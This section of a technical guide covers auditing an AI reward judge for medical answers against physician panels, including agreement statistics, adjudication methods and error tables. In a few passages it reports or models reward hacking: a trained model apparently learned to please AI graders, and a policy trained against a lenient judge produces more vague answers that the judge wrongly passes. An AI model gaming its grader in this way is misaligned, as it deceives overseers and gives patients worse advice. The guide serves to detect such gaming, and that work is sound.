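An auditor could go further and have an AI model rewrite every answer in the same plain style. This would hide the source well, but the panel would no longer be grading the same text as the judge. The rewriting model might correct a wrong dose, drop a caveat or introduce an error.

Tidying answers before the panel grades them would remove faults that matter to the reader. Suppose an answer puts the advice to go to hospital in the ninth of twelve paragraphs, and the judge scores it 0.90. Physicians might give it 0.60 because a frightened patient could miss the advice. They might give a tidy three-paragraph version 0.85, and an auditor who used that score would conclude that the judge was nearly right.

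The panel should therefore grade the original text. The auditor can safely standardise things the user would never see or care about, such as the font, file format and any label naming the model.

Rewriting the answers in a plain style is still useful as a separate experiment. Someone first has to check that each plain version makes the same claims as the original. Then one group of physicians grades the originals, another grades the plain versions, and the judge scores both. If the judge's average falls from 0.90 to 0.74 and the physicians' average falls from 0.66 to 0.64, the original style raises the judge's average by 0.14 more than it raises the physicians'.

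### What a blinded comparison of policies shows

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., 2026) reports a blinded comparison at the end of a medical training run. The researchers trained Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, on simulated consultations in which another AI model played the patient. The reward judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each consultation on diagnosis, treatment plan, communication and other qualities. The researchers then ran the trained and untrained models on the same 100 clinician-designed cases, and dropped three because the simulated patients had gone off script. Board-certified physicians read each pair of consultations, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B" in random order, and rated their preference on a five-point scale.

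For overall impression, the physicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% of the 97 cases and the untrained one in 10.3%, and rated the rest as ties. The trained model's advantage was largest for gathering information, where they preferred it in 90.7% of cases. On the safety of the treatment plan, they preferred the trained model in 42.3% of cases and the untrained one in 3.1%, and rated the two equal in 54.6%. The models did not differ significantly in how often they made things up.

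This is good evidence that training improved the policy, at least with simulated patients. The preference seems to come largely from more thorough questioning. Thoroughness is clinically valuable, but it could also help graders identify the model, since the typical consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23 during training.

A policy can improve under a judge that makes many mistakes, as long as the correct marks outweigh the wrong ones, so the result doesn't measure the judge's error rate. The policy might also have improved more under a better judge. The physicians' preferences can show which of the judge's marks were wrong only if someone compares the two on the same consultations.

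Even that comparison could be misleading, because a grader that always preferred the trained model would agree with the physicians in 85 of the 97 cases. Liévin and colleagues found a bias in this direction in a separate AI grader that they used for evaluation. It tended to score the trained model higher even in the 12 cases where the physicians didn't prefer it, by a median of 0.31 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.61 points in the other 85. The grader partly distinguished the two groups, but a higher score for the trained model was not good evidence that physicians would prefer it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to write answers that this kind of grader scores highly, since it had trained against similar scoring.

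To audit the judge, the panel needs pairs of answers written by the same policy at the same checkpoint. Those are the answers GRPO compares, and the judge can't choose between them by favoring the trained model in general. Comparing policies from before and after training tests whether the run was worthwhile, which a developer will usually also want to know.

### Written reasons and the right to abstain

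In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 graders spent four weeks assessing 5,062 AI-written proofs, mostly of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof, but not the name of the model that wrote it. They marked each proof as correct or incorrect, justified the decision in writing, and could comment on particular sentences.

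Writing out reasons takes time, but it makes graders identify a specific fault instead of relying on a sense that something is wrong. It also makes disagreements much easier to investigate later, because an auditor can learn what the judge missed from a reason like "never names a dose" but not from "too vague".

The graders could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. This is better than forcing a guess, but abstentions are not random. A policy may learn to write convoluted proofs because the judge wrongly accepts them, and if the auditor drops every proof that a grader can't follow, the audit will underestimate how often this happens. In *JudgmentBench*, where lawyers could skip tasks outside their field, the skip rate ranged from zero on some tasks to 22% on a summary of a credit agreement for the US securities regulator. The auditor should send each answer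 a grader skips to another specialist, and report how many answers nobody could grade.

Graders could also mark a verdict as uncertain. They did so for less than 3% of the proofs, so the option didn't become a way to avoid deciding. If one panelist marks a fifth of their grades as uncertain, either the instructions are unclear or the answers are outside that person's field.

### When graders use AI

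A panelist who asks a chatbot to check an answer is no longer independent of the judge, even if the chatbot is a different model. The earlier audit of a safety judge found that AI judges often miss the same errors, so the chatbot may reassure the physician about an answer whose errors the judge also missed. The panel would then agree with the judge more often, and the audit would overstate the judge's accuracy.

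Dekoninck and colleagues openly gave their graders AI help and tested whether it biased them. After the first several hundred proofs, the screen also showed a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that pointed out possible gaps and missing steps. The researchers had instructed the model not to give a verdict. The graders said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The researchers compared how often the graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after they introduced the summaries, and found no significant difference.

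That is reassuring but not conclusive. If the summaries helped graders find errors that o4-mini had noticed, agreement with o4-mini should have risen for that reason alone. Either the effect was small or something else offset it, and the team was also changing the mix of problems during the work. Showing the summaries for a random half of the answers would be a stronger check. Even then, with 150 answers in each half and agreement around 80%, chance could produce a difference of up to about 9 percentage points, so an audit of ordinary size could easily miss a moderate bias.

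It is safer to give graders no AI help on any grade that will count as a reference label. Dekoninck and colleagues withheld such help in experiments where o4-mini chose which proofs the graders would see. If the auditor allows help, it shouldn't come from the model that wrote the answers. As a judge, o4-mini correctly graded 81.3% of its own proofs, a lower rate than for proofs by any of the three other models in the comparison.

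Panelists need to look things up. The instructions can allow drug references, clinical guidelines, statutes and legal databases, and prohibit chatbots and the AI summaries that some search engines place above their results. Nobody can fully enforce this when physicians work from home. The form can ask whether they used AI, with no penalty for saying yes, so that the auditor can at least set aside the grades where they report using it.

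### A plan for the grading sessions

The auditor should test the instructions in a pilot and then freeze them, since a change halfway through would make early and late grades hard to compare. In their pilot, Dekoninck and colleagues had four experienced graders assess about 300 proofs, with about 35% of them graded by two people. They then clarified the instructions, which set out how many omissions a correct proof may contain.

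Suppose each physician has booked 12 hours, in sessions of no more than two hours, and needs ten minutes per answer:

| Stage | Answers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples that the group discusses | 6 | 1 hour |
| Grading new answers | 60 | 10 hours |
| Grading repeated answers | 5 | 50 minutes |
| Guessing the source of answers already graded | 20 | 10 minutes |

The training examples should come from outside the audit sample and include borderline cases, such as an answer that meets half of a compound criterion. Training for panelists who will grade without the rubric should cover only how to use the form, because discussing what makes an answer good would teach them the auditor's opinion. After training, panelists don't discuss answers with one another until all the grades are in.

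The auditor gives each physician the answers in a different random order. If everyone graded the latest checkpoint last, the effects of tiredness on their grades would look like a change in the policy. In comparisons, the auditor also randomises which answer appears on the left.

Each physician sees the five repeated answers again at least one session later, without warning, to measure how consistent their grading is. When physicians compare two answers, the repeated pair should have its sides swapped. Each new audit should also include a few answers from the previous one. If the panel grades those answers more harshly than before, its standards have shifted, and that shift may explain an apparent rise in the judge's errors.

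A time limit keeps one difficult answer from using up a session. Yang, Chen and colleagues asked lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation. That limit is also reasonable for medical answers that usually take ten minutes. A physician who reaches it gives the best grade they can and marks it as uncertain. The form should record the time spent and pause when nobody is using it. The lawyers' records included 56 times of more than half an hour, and the longest was 3,244 minutes, over two days. Very short times matter more, because a physician who grades a long answer in 40 seconds probably hasn't read it.

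For each answer, the physician enters a grade and writes a sentence or two explaining it. The form locks both once they are submitted, so nobody can go back and change early grades to match a pattern they think they have noticed. The training, repeats and guesses take two of each physician's 12 hours, so the 845 readings in the earlier budget would need 15 physicians instead of 12.

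## Handling disagreement among the experts

Two physicians who grade the same answer independently will sometimes give it different marks. The auditor has to know how often this happens, and why, before turning the marks into reference labels. If nearly half the panel rejects a label, the judge's disagreement with that label is poor evidence that the judge made a mistake.

### Measuring agreement

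Percentage agreement is the share of items that two graders mark the same way. It can be high even if one of them doesn't read the items. Suppose physician A reads 100 answers carefully, passes 90 and fails 10, while physician B passes all 100 without reading them. They agree on the 90 answers that A passed, so their percentage agreement is 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

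$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement the two would reach if each kept the same pass rate but assigned marks at random. A passes 90% of the answers and B passes 100%, so by chance they would both pass 0.90 × 1.00 = 90% and both fail 0.10 × 0 = 0%. That makes $p_e$ 0.90 and kappa (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0, which reflects that B gives every answer the same mark and so provides no information about which ones deserve to pass.

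Kappa can also be low for a careful panel when most items deserve the same mark. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), pairs of oncologists answered questions about patients from their medical records. On 40 simple questions from a public database, they agreed 75.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 because 72.5% of the answers were "False", which made chance agreement high. On harder questions from a Munich hospital's records, agreement was almost the same, at 74.6%, but kappa was 0.60.

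Some researchers add a statistic called Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most marks are the same. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports it beside percentage agreement and kappa. But in the example above, AC1 is 0.89 even though B read nothing. The auditor should therefore publish the counts behind the statistics, so that readers can see that B agreed with none of A's 10 fails.

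Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, so ordered grades need a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician and a pair of AI models sorted 20 clinical facts into critical, supporting and peripheral. They matched on 14 and were one grade apart on the other six. Unweighted kappa was 0.55. With half credit for adjacent grades, observed agreement rises to 0.85 and chance agreement to 0.595, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.63. With only 20 facts, the 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 0.86.

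Cohen's kappa also compares only two graders at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, missing grades, and any type of scale. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a numerical scale, the usual version squares the difference between grades, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Two Greek lawyers who scored exam answers from 1 to 10 for *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) reached an alpha of 0.74.

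A panel's agreement depends on what its members are asked to judge, so no single score describes the panel in general. The ten physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) had an average kappa of 0.61 when they judged whether short answers were correct. When they rated how difficult the questions were, their alpha was only 0.21.

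### Where physicians disagree in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the sources of disagreement in 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each judgment records whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and most cases had two graders. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce disagreement in about 35% of pairs of judgments, and the chance-corrected agreement score is only about 0.38.

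The researchers used a statistical model to divide the variance of the marks into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was for | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The first row measures how much physicians differ in overall strictness. Its square root is about 0.07, so a typical physician's pass rate differs from the average by about 7 percentage points. The second row reflects how much more often answers meet some criteria than others.

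The 81.8% in the last row includes both disagreement among physicians and real differences between answers, because the model has no term for whether a particular answer deserves to pass. Pairs of physicians disagreed 22% of the time, which implies a variance of about 0.11 among marks on the same case. Most of that variance is in the last row, where it makes up roughly 70% of the total. The rest of the row comes from the panel correctly telling good answers from bad ones.

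When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement instead of the marks, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. Medical specialty, the wording of criteria and the benchmark's own topic labels explained little more. Disagreement was highest on answers of middling quality, though this is partly true by definition, because physicians can't disagree on a case that everyone passes. A program given the full text of each case predicted which ones would divide the physicians no better than chance. An auditor therefore can't identify the contentious cases beforehand and assign a single grader to the rest.

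#### Removing harsh graders

When the researchers removed the marks of seven physicians they had identified as outliers, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. If a HealthBench-style panel disagrees too much, replacing its harshest members will probably change very little. Removing people because they disagree with their colleagues also makes the remaining panel look more certain than the profession is.

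Experts on a small panel can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written answers to mental health messages on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the answers rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30. The psychiatrists' average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On one quality, alpha, a measure of agreement, was −0.20, which means they disagreed more than chance would predict.

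Interviews suggested that the three raters disagreed because of different priorities rather than carelessness. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave most weight to the person's culture. The study used broad ratings, whereas HealthBench uses narrow criteria, and three raters are too few to show how common such differences are. But an auditor with three psychiatrists has the same problem, and removing the strictest one would settle a clinical dispute without any discussion of its merits.

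#### Rewriting prompts

For part of the HealthBench data, other physicians had already recorded whether each prompt involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which more information could resolve, while irreducible uncertainty comes from open questions in medicine.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
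|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. The odds are the number of disagreements divided by the number of agreements, and they rose from 13.2/86.8 to 28.0/72.0, a factor of about 2.55. One possible reason for the difference is that physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should mention this, but if the prompt leaves out the patient's age, each may imagine a different patient.

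The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of it would remain even with better prompts. But if rewriting lowered the disagreement rate in the 3,420 cases with reducible uncertainty to 13.2%, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 disagreements in the table (31%) would disappear. That is an upper estimate, since nobody tested rewritten prompts. Prompts with missing information may also have more criteria about asking for context, which produced more disagreement (30.0%) than any other group.

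Filling every gap in the training prompts would be a mistake, because real patients leave things out and the policy has to learn how to respond. The auditor can often get the same benefit by specifying in the criterion what a good answer does when a fact is missing, such as asking for the patient's weight before giving a dose.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling data and interviewed ten people who had done it. They argue that the right fix depends on the source of the problem, and cite research in which managers treated all low agreement as careless work and refused to pay for it. Retraining graders does nothing for a criterion that is unclear to everyone. For a specialist panel, five causes cover most cases:

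| Cause | Invented example | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A physician overlooks a dose in the ninth paragraph | The physician changes the mark on a second look | Correct the label, and retrain or rest a grader who slips often |
| Unclear criterion | "Explains the risks" doesn't say how many | The same criterion divides physicians on many answers | Reword it and regrade the answers it affects |
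| Missing facts | A dosing question omits the patient's kidney function | The written reasons assume different patients | State what a good answer should do without the fact |
| Different specialty or jurisdiction | Two lawyers apply the limitation periods of different countries | The split follows the graders' backgrounds | Use graders from the field or country the prompt concerns |
| Real dispute | Two specialists follow conflicting guidelines | Both keep their marks and can cite support | Keep both views on record |

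To find slips, the auditor can return a disputed mark to both physicians, showing each their own written reasons but not the other's mark. The hidden repeats from the grading sessions also help, because a physician who often contradicts their own earlier marks is making slips. Two physicians who consistently contradict each other probably hold different views. Researchers rarely check graders against their own earlier marks. Harvey and colleagues cite figures showing that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research report how consistent graders were with themselves. Nobody in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so an auditor cannot separate slips from stable differences of opinion there.

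Rewording a criterion also changes what the audit measures. The judge scored the training answers with the old wording, so the auditor should record the unclear criterion as a fault in the rubric. The new wording applies to the judge only once the developer uses it in training.

Experts often disagree about specific claims. In *RELIANCE* (2026), experts checked health claims in social media videos about pregnancy. One considered hot baths a miscarriage risk, while another thought they were fine. Asking a third expert would produce a label for that claim, but it wouldn't settle whether hot baths are a risk.

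Many disagreements are harmless. In the Munich part of the study by Moll and colleagues, the two oncologists agreed on 65.2% of 500 questions. A senior haematologist settled another 143 and sorted them by type. In 39.2% of these, the two answers were equivalent or interchangeable, and in 36.4% one oncologist had made a mistake too small to affect treatment. Only 8.4% would have changed the patient's care. The oncologists picked some answers from fixed options but entered others as lists or free text, which can differ in form and still mean the same thing. An audit that uses marks of met or not met will probably have a smaller share of harmless disagreements, because two different marks can't be equivalent.

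### Ways to form a reference label

A **majority vote** takes little effort and is easy to repeat, and the median serves the same purpose for numerical ratings. But two like-minded graders on a panel of three will outvote the third. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the study's author and one of two independent clinicians agreed so closely that the majority nearly always matched the author. The study therefore treats the two independent clinicians as separate references and the majority as secondary. *Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning* also warns that the most popular answer among surgeons can reflect local habit.

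QEDBench and the myeloma study both sent disagreements to another expert. In the myeloma study, a haematologist saw both oncologists' answers and comments side by side and could choose either answer or write a third. Seeing the reasons makes it easier to spot a missed fact, but also easier to defer to the more senior colleague. A good compromise is to have the expert grade the answer blind first, then read the reasons with the names removed.

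The auditor shouldn't call in an adjudicator only when the judge and the panel disagree. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers AI that reads eye images, found that some studies with a single grader did this. Suppose a physician and the judge are each wrong on 10 of 100 marks, with the same mistake on 4. They disagree on 12 marks. Even a perfect adjudicator will see only those 12 and decide 6 for the judge and 6 against it. The judge then appears to be right on 94 marks when it is right on 90, because nobody reviewed the 4 mistakes it shares with the physician.

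The original graders can discuss a disagreement until they agree, which works well for slips and unclear criteria. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* compared discussion with a third pathologist's vote for settling disagreements about which cells were dividing. The two methods' counts of dividing cells differed by 0.22%, and software trained on the two sets of labels performed almost identically. But whether a cell is dividing has a fairly definite answer. When the question is whether advice to a suicidal patient is too directive, the graders may just adopt the view of whoever argues best, so the auditor should save everyone's original marks beforehand.

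In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a statistical model that estimates each grader's accuracy and the correct labels together. It can start from the majority labels and count how often each physician credits criteria that the majority marked as met, and how often they credit criteria that the majority marked as not met. It then recalculates the probability of every label, giving more weight to physicians who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The method can overrule a careless majority. But it assumes that each item has one correct label and that physicians make their mistakes independently, so it will count physicians who share a misconception as accurate. It also needs plenty of data. If a physician grades 60 answers and a tenth of them deserve to fail, the estimate of how often that physician wrongly passes an answer is based on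 six answers.

**Keeping the spread of votes.** The auditor can also record the share of the panel that credited a criterion, such as 60%, and compare the judge with that figure. This suits real disputes, because the auditor doesn't have to declare one side wrong. It needs more graders than the other methods, since two physicians can only produce shares of 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Five physicians, three to two

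In a hypothetical case, a criterion requires the answer to tell a patient to go to hospital the same day. The answer advises getting checked "as soon as possible". Three physicians judge that this meets the criterion, and two judge that it doesn't.

A sixth specialist, an emergency physician, rejects it. If the first five discuss the case instead, the two dissenters argue that some patients would wait until after the weekend, and the other three change their minds.

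For the statistical model, suppose that the three who credited the criterion are known to be lenient. They credit 95% of criteria that are met, but also 40% of those that are not. The two who rejected it are right 90% of the time either way, and 70% of all criteria are met. The model multiplies each possibility by how well it explains the five votes:

$$\text{met: } 0.70 \times 0.95^3 \times 0.10^2 \approx 0.0060 \qquad \text{not met: } 0.30 \times 0.40^3 \times 0.90^2 \approx 0.0156$$

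The probability that the criterion is met is 0.0060 / (0.0060 + 0.0156), or about 28%, so the three lenient votes count for less than the two strict ones.

| Method | Reference label | Score for a judge that credits it | Score for a judge that rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | met | 1 | 0 |
| Further expert | not met | 0 | 1 |
| Discussion | not met | 0 | 1 |
| Statistical model | 28% likely to be met | 0.28 | 0.72 |
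| Spread of votes | 60% met | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The same judge can score anything from 0 to 1 on this item, depending on how the auditor handles the experts' disagreement. The plan should therefore name the method before grading starts, and the auditor should keep every vote so that others can recalculate the result. If the method uses the spread of votes, a yes-or-no judge can score at most 0.60, so the auditor also has to report that maximum.

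The choice of method can also change which judge looks best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared how well five AI judges identified toxic online comments. The human raters had to pick one option, even if they thought two were reasonable. The researchers tested different assumptions about how many raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If the figure was 20% or less, the judge that matched the most majority labels was also the best at deciding which comments to block. At 30%, that judge made the same decision as the humans on only 55% of comments, while another judge did so on 84%.

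An auditor can add a third option to the grading form, "could reasonably go either way", so that a specialist who would accept either mark doesn't have to choose one at random. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it.

### Whether to drop disputed answers

Some auditors compare the judge with the panel only on items where the experts agree, because they hold that the other items have no correct label. This nearly always makes the judge look better. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four people labelled AI answers to mathematical and medical questions. The judge's kappa was 0.70 against the majority label, which excluded three items where the four split evenly, and 0.93 on the items where all four agreed.

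*Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026) shows the effect clearly in a test of a judge that compares pairs of medical texts. Two annotators agreed on 146 of 200 pairs, and the judge matched their shared answer on 128 of those, or 87.7%, with a kappa of 0.84. The judge wasn't scored on the other 54 pairs, but it could have matched at most one annotator on each. Averaged over the two annotators, its agreement across all 200 pairs was therefore at most (128 + 27) / 200, or 77.5%. That is close to the 73% on which the annotators agreed with each other.

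Items that are hard for experts tend to be hard for AI judges too. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* compared how AI models and anaesthetists classified patients by how ill they were before surgery. The models disagreed with the most common human answer mainly when the anaesthetists were themselves divided. The study attributes this to ambiguous case descriptions rather than gross errors by the models. Whatever the cause, an auditor who drops such cases removes most of the disagreements the audit was meant to examine.

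Dropping disputed answers from the audit becomes a bigger problem during training, because if the judge rewards vague answers that physicians find borderline, the policy will learn to write more of them. Suppose the panel splits on 10% of answers at the first checkpoint and 25% at the third. An auditor who drops all the disputed answers might report the same accuracy both times and miss the increase. The share of disputed answers is therefore worth tracking at every checkpoint.

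Dropping an item is reasonable if it is broken, for instance because the answer was cut off or the prompt refers to a missing attachment. The decision should follow a rule in the plan, and whoever makes it shouldn't know the judge's mark. The auditor then reports how many items were dropped and how much they could have changed the result. Moll and colleagues excluded 31 of their 500 questions, nearly all because both oncologists had declined to answer. Their best AI system scored 79.6% on the remaining 469. Its score would have been 74.7% if it had got all 31 wrong and 80.9% if it had got them all right.

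The auditor can report the judge's results separately for items on which the panel was unanimous and items on which it was split. If the judge gives credit that all five physicians on a panel reject, that is strong evidence against the judge. The evidence is much weaker if only three of the five reject it, but a judge that sides with the lenient minority in nearly every such case is probably too lenient.

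## Measuring the judge's errors against the panel

Once every sampled answer has a reference label, the auditor can count the answers on which the judge and the panel differ. A figure such as "90% agreement" combines two kinds of error that have very different effects in training, so the auditor has to count each kind separately.

### The error table

In an invented audit, the judge and the panel each pass or fail the same 200 answers:

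| | Panel passes | Panel fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 90 | 10 (false positives) | 100 |
| Judge fails | 10 (false negatives) | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts:

- The false positive rate is the share of the panel's fails that the judge passes, 10/100 or 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of the panel's passes that the judge fails, also 10/100.
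- Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the panel confirms, 90/100.
- Recall is the share of the panel's passes that the judge also passes, 90/100.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.90}{0.90 + 0.90} = 0.90$$

This formula leaves out the 90 answers that both the judge and the panel fail. Macro-F1 includes them because it averages the F1 for passes with the F1 for fails.

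The same table works for single criteria, but the error types are reversed for criteria that describe faults. *JHealthBench-L* uses HealthBench's grading instructions, under which the judge marks a fault as "met" when the answer contains it. A judge that misses a fault marks it "not met", which looks like a false negative even though the policy has received credit it didn't earn. The auditor should recode the marks before counting, so that "credit" always means the mark that raises the score.

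Pooling all criteria can hide the dangerous errors identified in the audit plan. If 50 out of 1,000 marks concern doses, and the judge gets 15 of those wrong and everything else right, it agrees with the panel on 98.5% of all marks but gets 30% of the dose marks wrong. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) recommends validating a medical judge against physicians separately for each criterion, since good agreement on factual completeness is weak evidence of good agreement on safety. If each prompt has its own rubric, the auditor can group the criteria by type.

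### Why training finds the false positives

Training makes answers that the judge passes more common, so the sample contains more false positives, and false negatives disappear from it.

Suppose the 200 answers above are of four kinds. The judge passes 90 sound, conventional answers and 10 vague ones that the panel fails. It fails 90 plainly wrong answers and 10 that are sound but unusual. Training then makes the kinds that the judge passes nine times as common relative to the kinds that it fails. The judge itself doesn't change. A new sample of 200 answers would look like this:

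| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, conventional (both pass) | 90 | 162 |
| Vague (only the judge passes) | 10 | 18 |
| Sound, unusual (only the panel passes) | 10 | 2 |
| Plainly wrong (both fail) | 90 | 18 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 1% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 50% |

The judge now passes half of the bad answers, even though agreement is unchanged and F1 has improved. Macro-F1 falls, but it doesn't show which kind of error grew. The low false negative rate is also misleading, because the judge still fails every unusual answer and the rate is low only because the policy has almost stopped writing them. An auditor who wants to know what the policy has lost should look at the false negatives from the baseline audit.

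The policy in this example has improved, from 50% sound answers to 82%. But more training against this judge won't remove the vague answers, because they get the same reward as the sound ones. If vague answers score even slightly higher, perhaps because they seem to meet more criteria, they will start to replace the sound ones.

The false positive rate also becomes harder to measure as the policy improves. After training, the panel fails only 36 of the 200 answers, so the 95% interval around the 50% false positive rate runs from about 34% to 66%. Later audits need to sample more answers from the strata where failures are likely and apply the weighting described earlier.

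### Comparing the judge with the experts

Experts disagree with one another, so a judge can't match all of them. Researchers often test whether a judge agrees with an expert as closely as another expert would.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in law and finance, compares AI judges with experts. On 101 of the tasks, two experts and three AI judges marked which rubric criteria the answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met.

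| Grader | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro-F1 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two better judges score slightly higher than the human expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1, so neither is clearly better or worse than the expert. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper, which is reasonable for a benchmark. A developer choosing a reward judge would also need to know whether its errors tend to give too much credit or too little. A judge may give too much credit in nearly all of its disagreements with a lawyer, even if its kappa is the same as that between two lawyers who disagree in both directions on close calls.

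#### One expert or the consensus

*PRBench* compares the judge with individual experts, and individual experts with each other. Many studies instead compare the judge with the panel's consensus, then compare that agreement rate with the rate between individual experts, which favours the judge. If physicians are each right on 90% of answers and make independent errors, two of them agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). A judge that matches a perfect consensus on 86% appears to outperform the physicians, although it is less accurate than any of them.

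Philipp and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each of their ten physicians with the majority vote of the other nine. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the full panel's consensus, well above the 0.612 between pairs of physicians but slightly below the 0.709 between a physician and the rest of the panel. The other eight judges scored between 0.327 and 0.616.

The same study found that four of five judges passed their own model's answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth was harsher on its own answers. An overall kappa can hide this kind of bias, so an auditor whose judge and policy come from the same family should compare the judge's false positive rate on the policy's answers with its rate on another model's answers.

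#### Choosing among several judges

*JHealthBench-L* tested nine judge configurations on 997 criterion marks. Two physicians had marked each answer, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The judges scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled labels on a balanced version of F1, while the physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

The two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same settled labels, both above the best judge, so the earlier result doesn't show that the judges were better than the physicians. The physicians' scores are somewhat inflated because their own marks helped to form the labels. Another check used labels from HealthBench's physicians on 52 of the cases in their original English form. The AI graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against individual physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another.

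To choose a judge, the researchers set a non-inferiority rule before comparing the candidates. A candidate counted as non-inferior if the 95% interval for its difference from the best candidate lay entirely above −0.03. Among the non-inferior candidates, they would prefer a model they could run themselves, then the cheapest commercial one.

| Candidate | Difference from the best | 95% interval | Non-inferior? |
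|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −0.005 | −0.026 to 0.016 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | −0.027 | −0.050 to −0.006 | no |

The best candidate was Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, a model they could run themselves, and it became the main grader. Gemini 3.8 Flash became the second grader.

A rule like this stops a developer from paying more for a difference that may be due to chance. But it compares candidates only with one another, so a poor one will pass if all of them are poor. For a reward judge, the rule should also require a minimum performance against a left-out physician and cap the false positive rate.

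F1 alone wouldn't have been enough to choose a reward judge here. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850, almost the same as Qwen's 0.851. But when the researchers added up the marks for each answer, Qwen's total scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the reference scores, and Opus's only 0.65. Training uses the total score, and its accuracy depends on the weights of the wrongly marked criteria and whether several errors fall on the same answer.

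All nine candidate judges were stricter on average than the reference labels, so AI judges aren't always lenient, at least on answers from models that haven't trained against them. Qwen gave a different mark on 6% to 8% of criteria when it graded the same material again. An auditor should therefore use the marks that the policy received in training, if the developer saved them, or rerun the judge several times to see how much its marks vary.

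### The alternative annotator test

In 2025 Nitay Calderon and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether an AI judge can replace a human annotator. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to its benchmark of law exam questions. Three legal experts, all with a Swiss master's degree in law, independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. The judge's score was the lowest of the scores given by three AI models.

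The test leaves out one expert at a time. For each answer, it checks whether the judge or the left-out expert is closer to the average of the other two. Suppose the experts give an answer 4, 7 and 8, and the judge gives it 6:

| Expert left out | Average of the other two | Expert's distance | Judge's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one who gave 4 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| The one who gave 7 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
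| The one who gave 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

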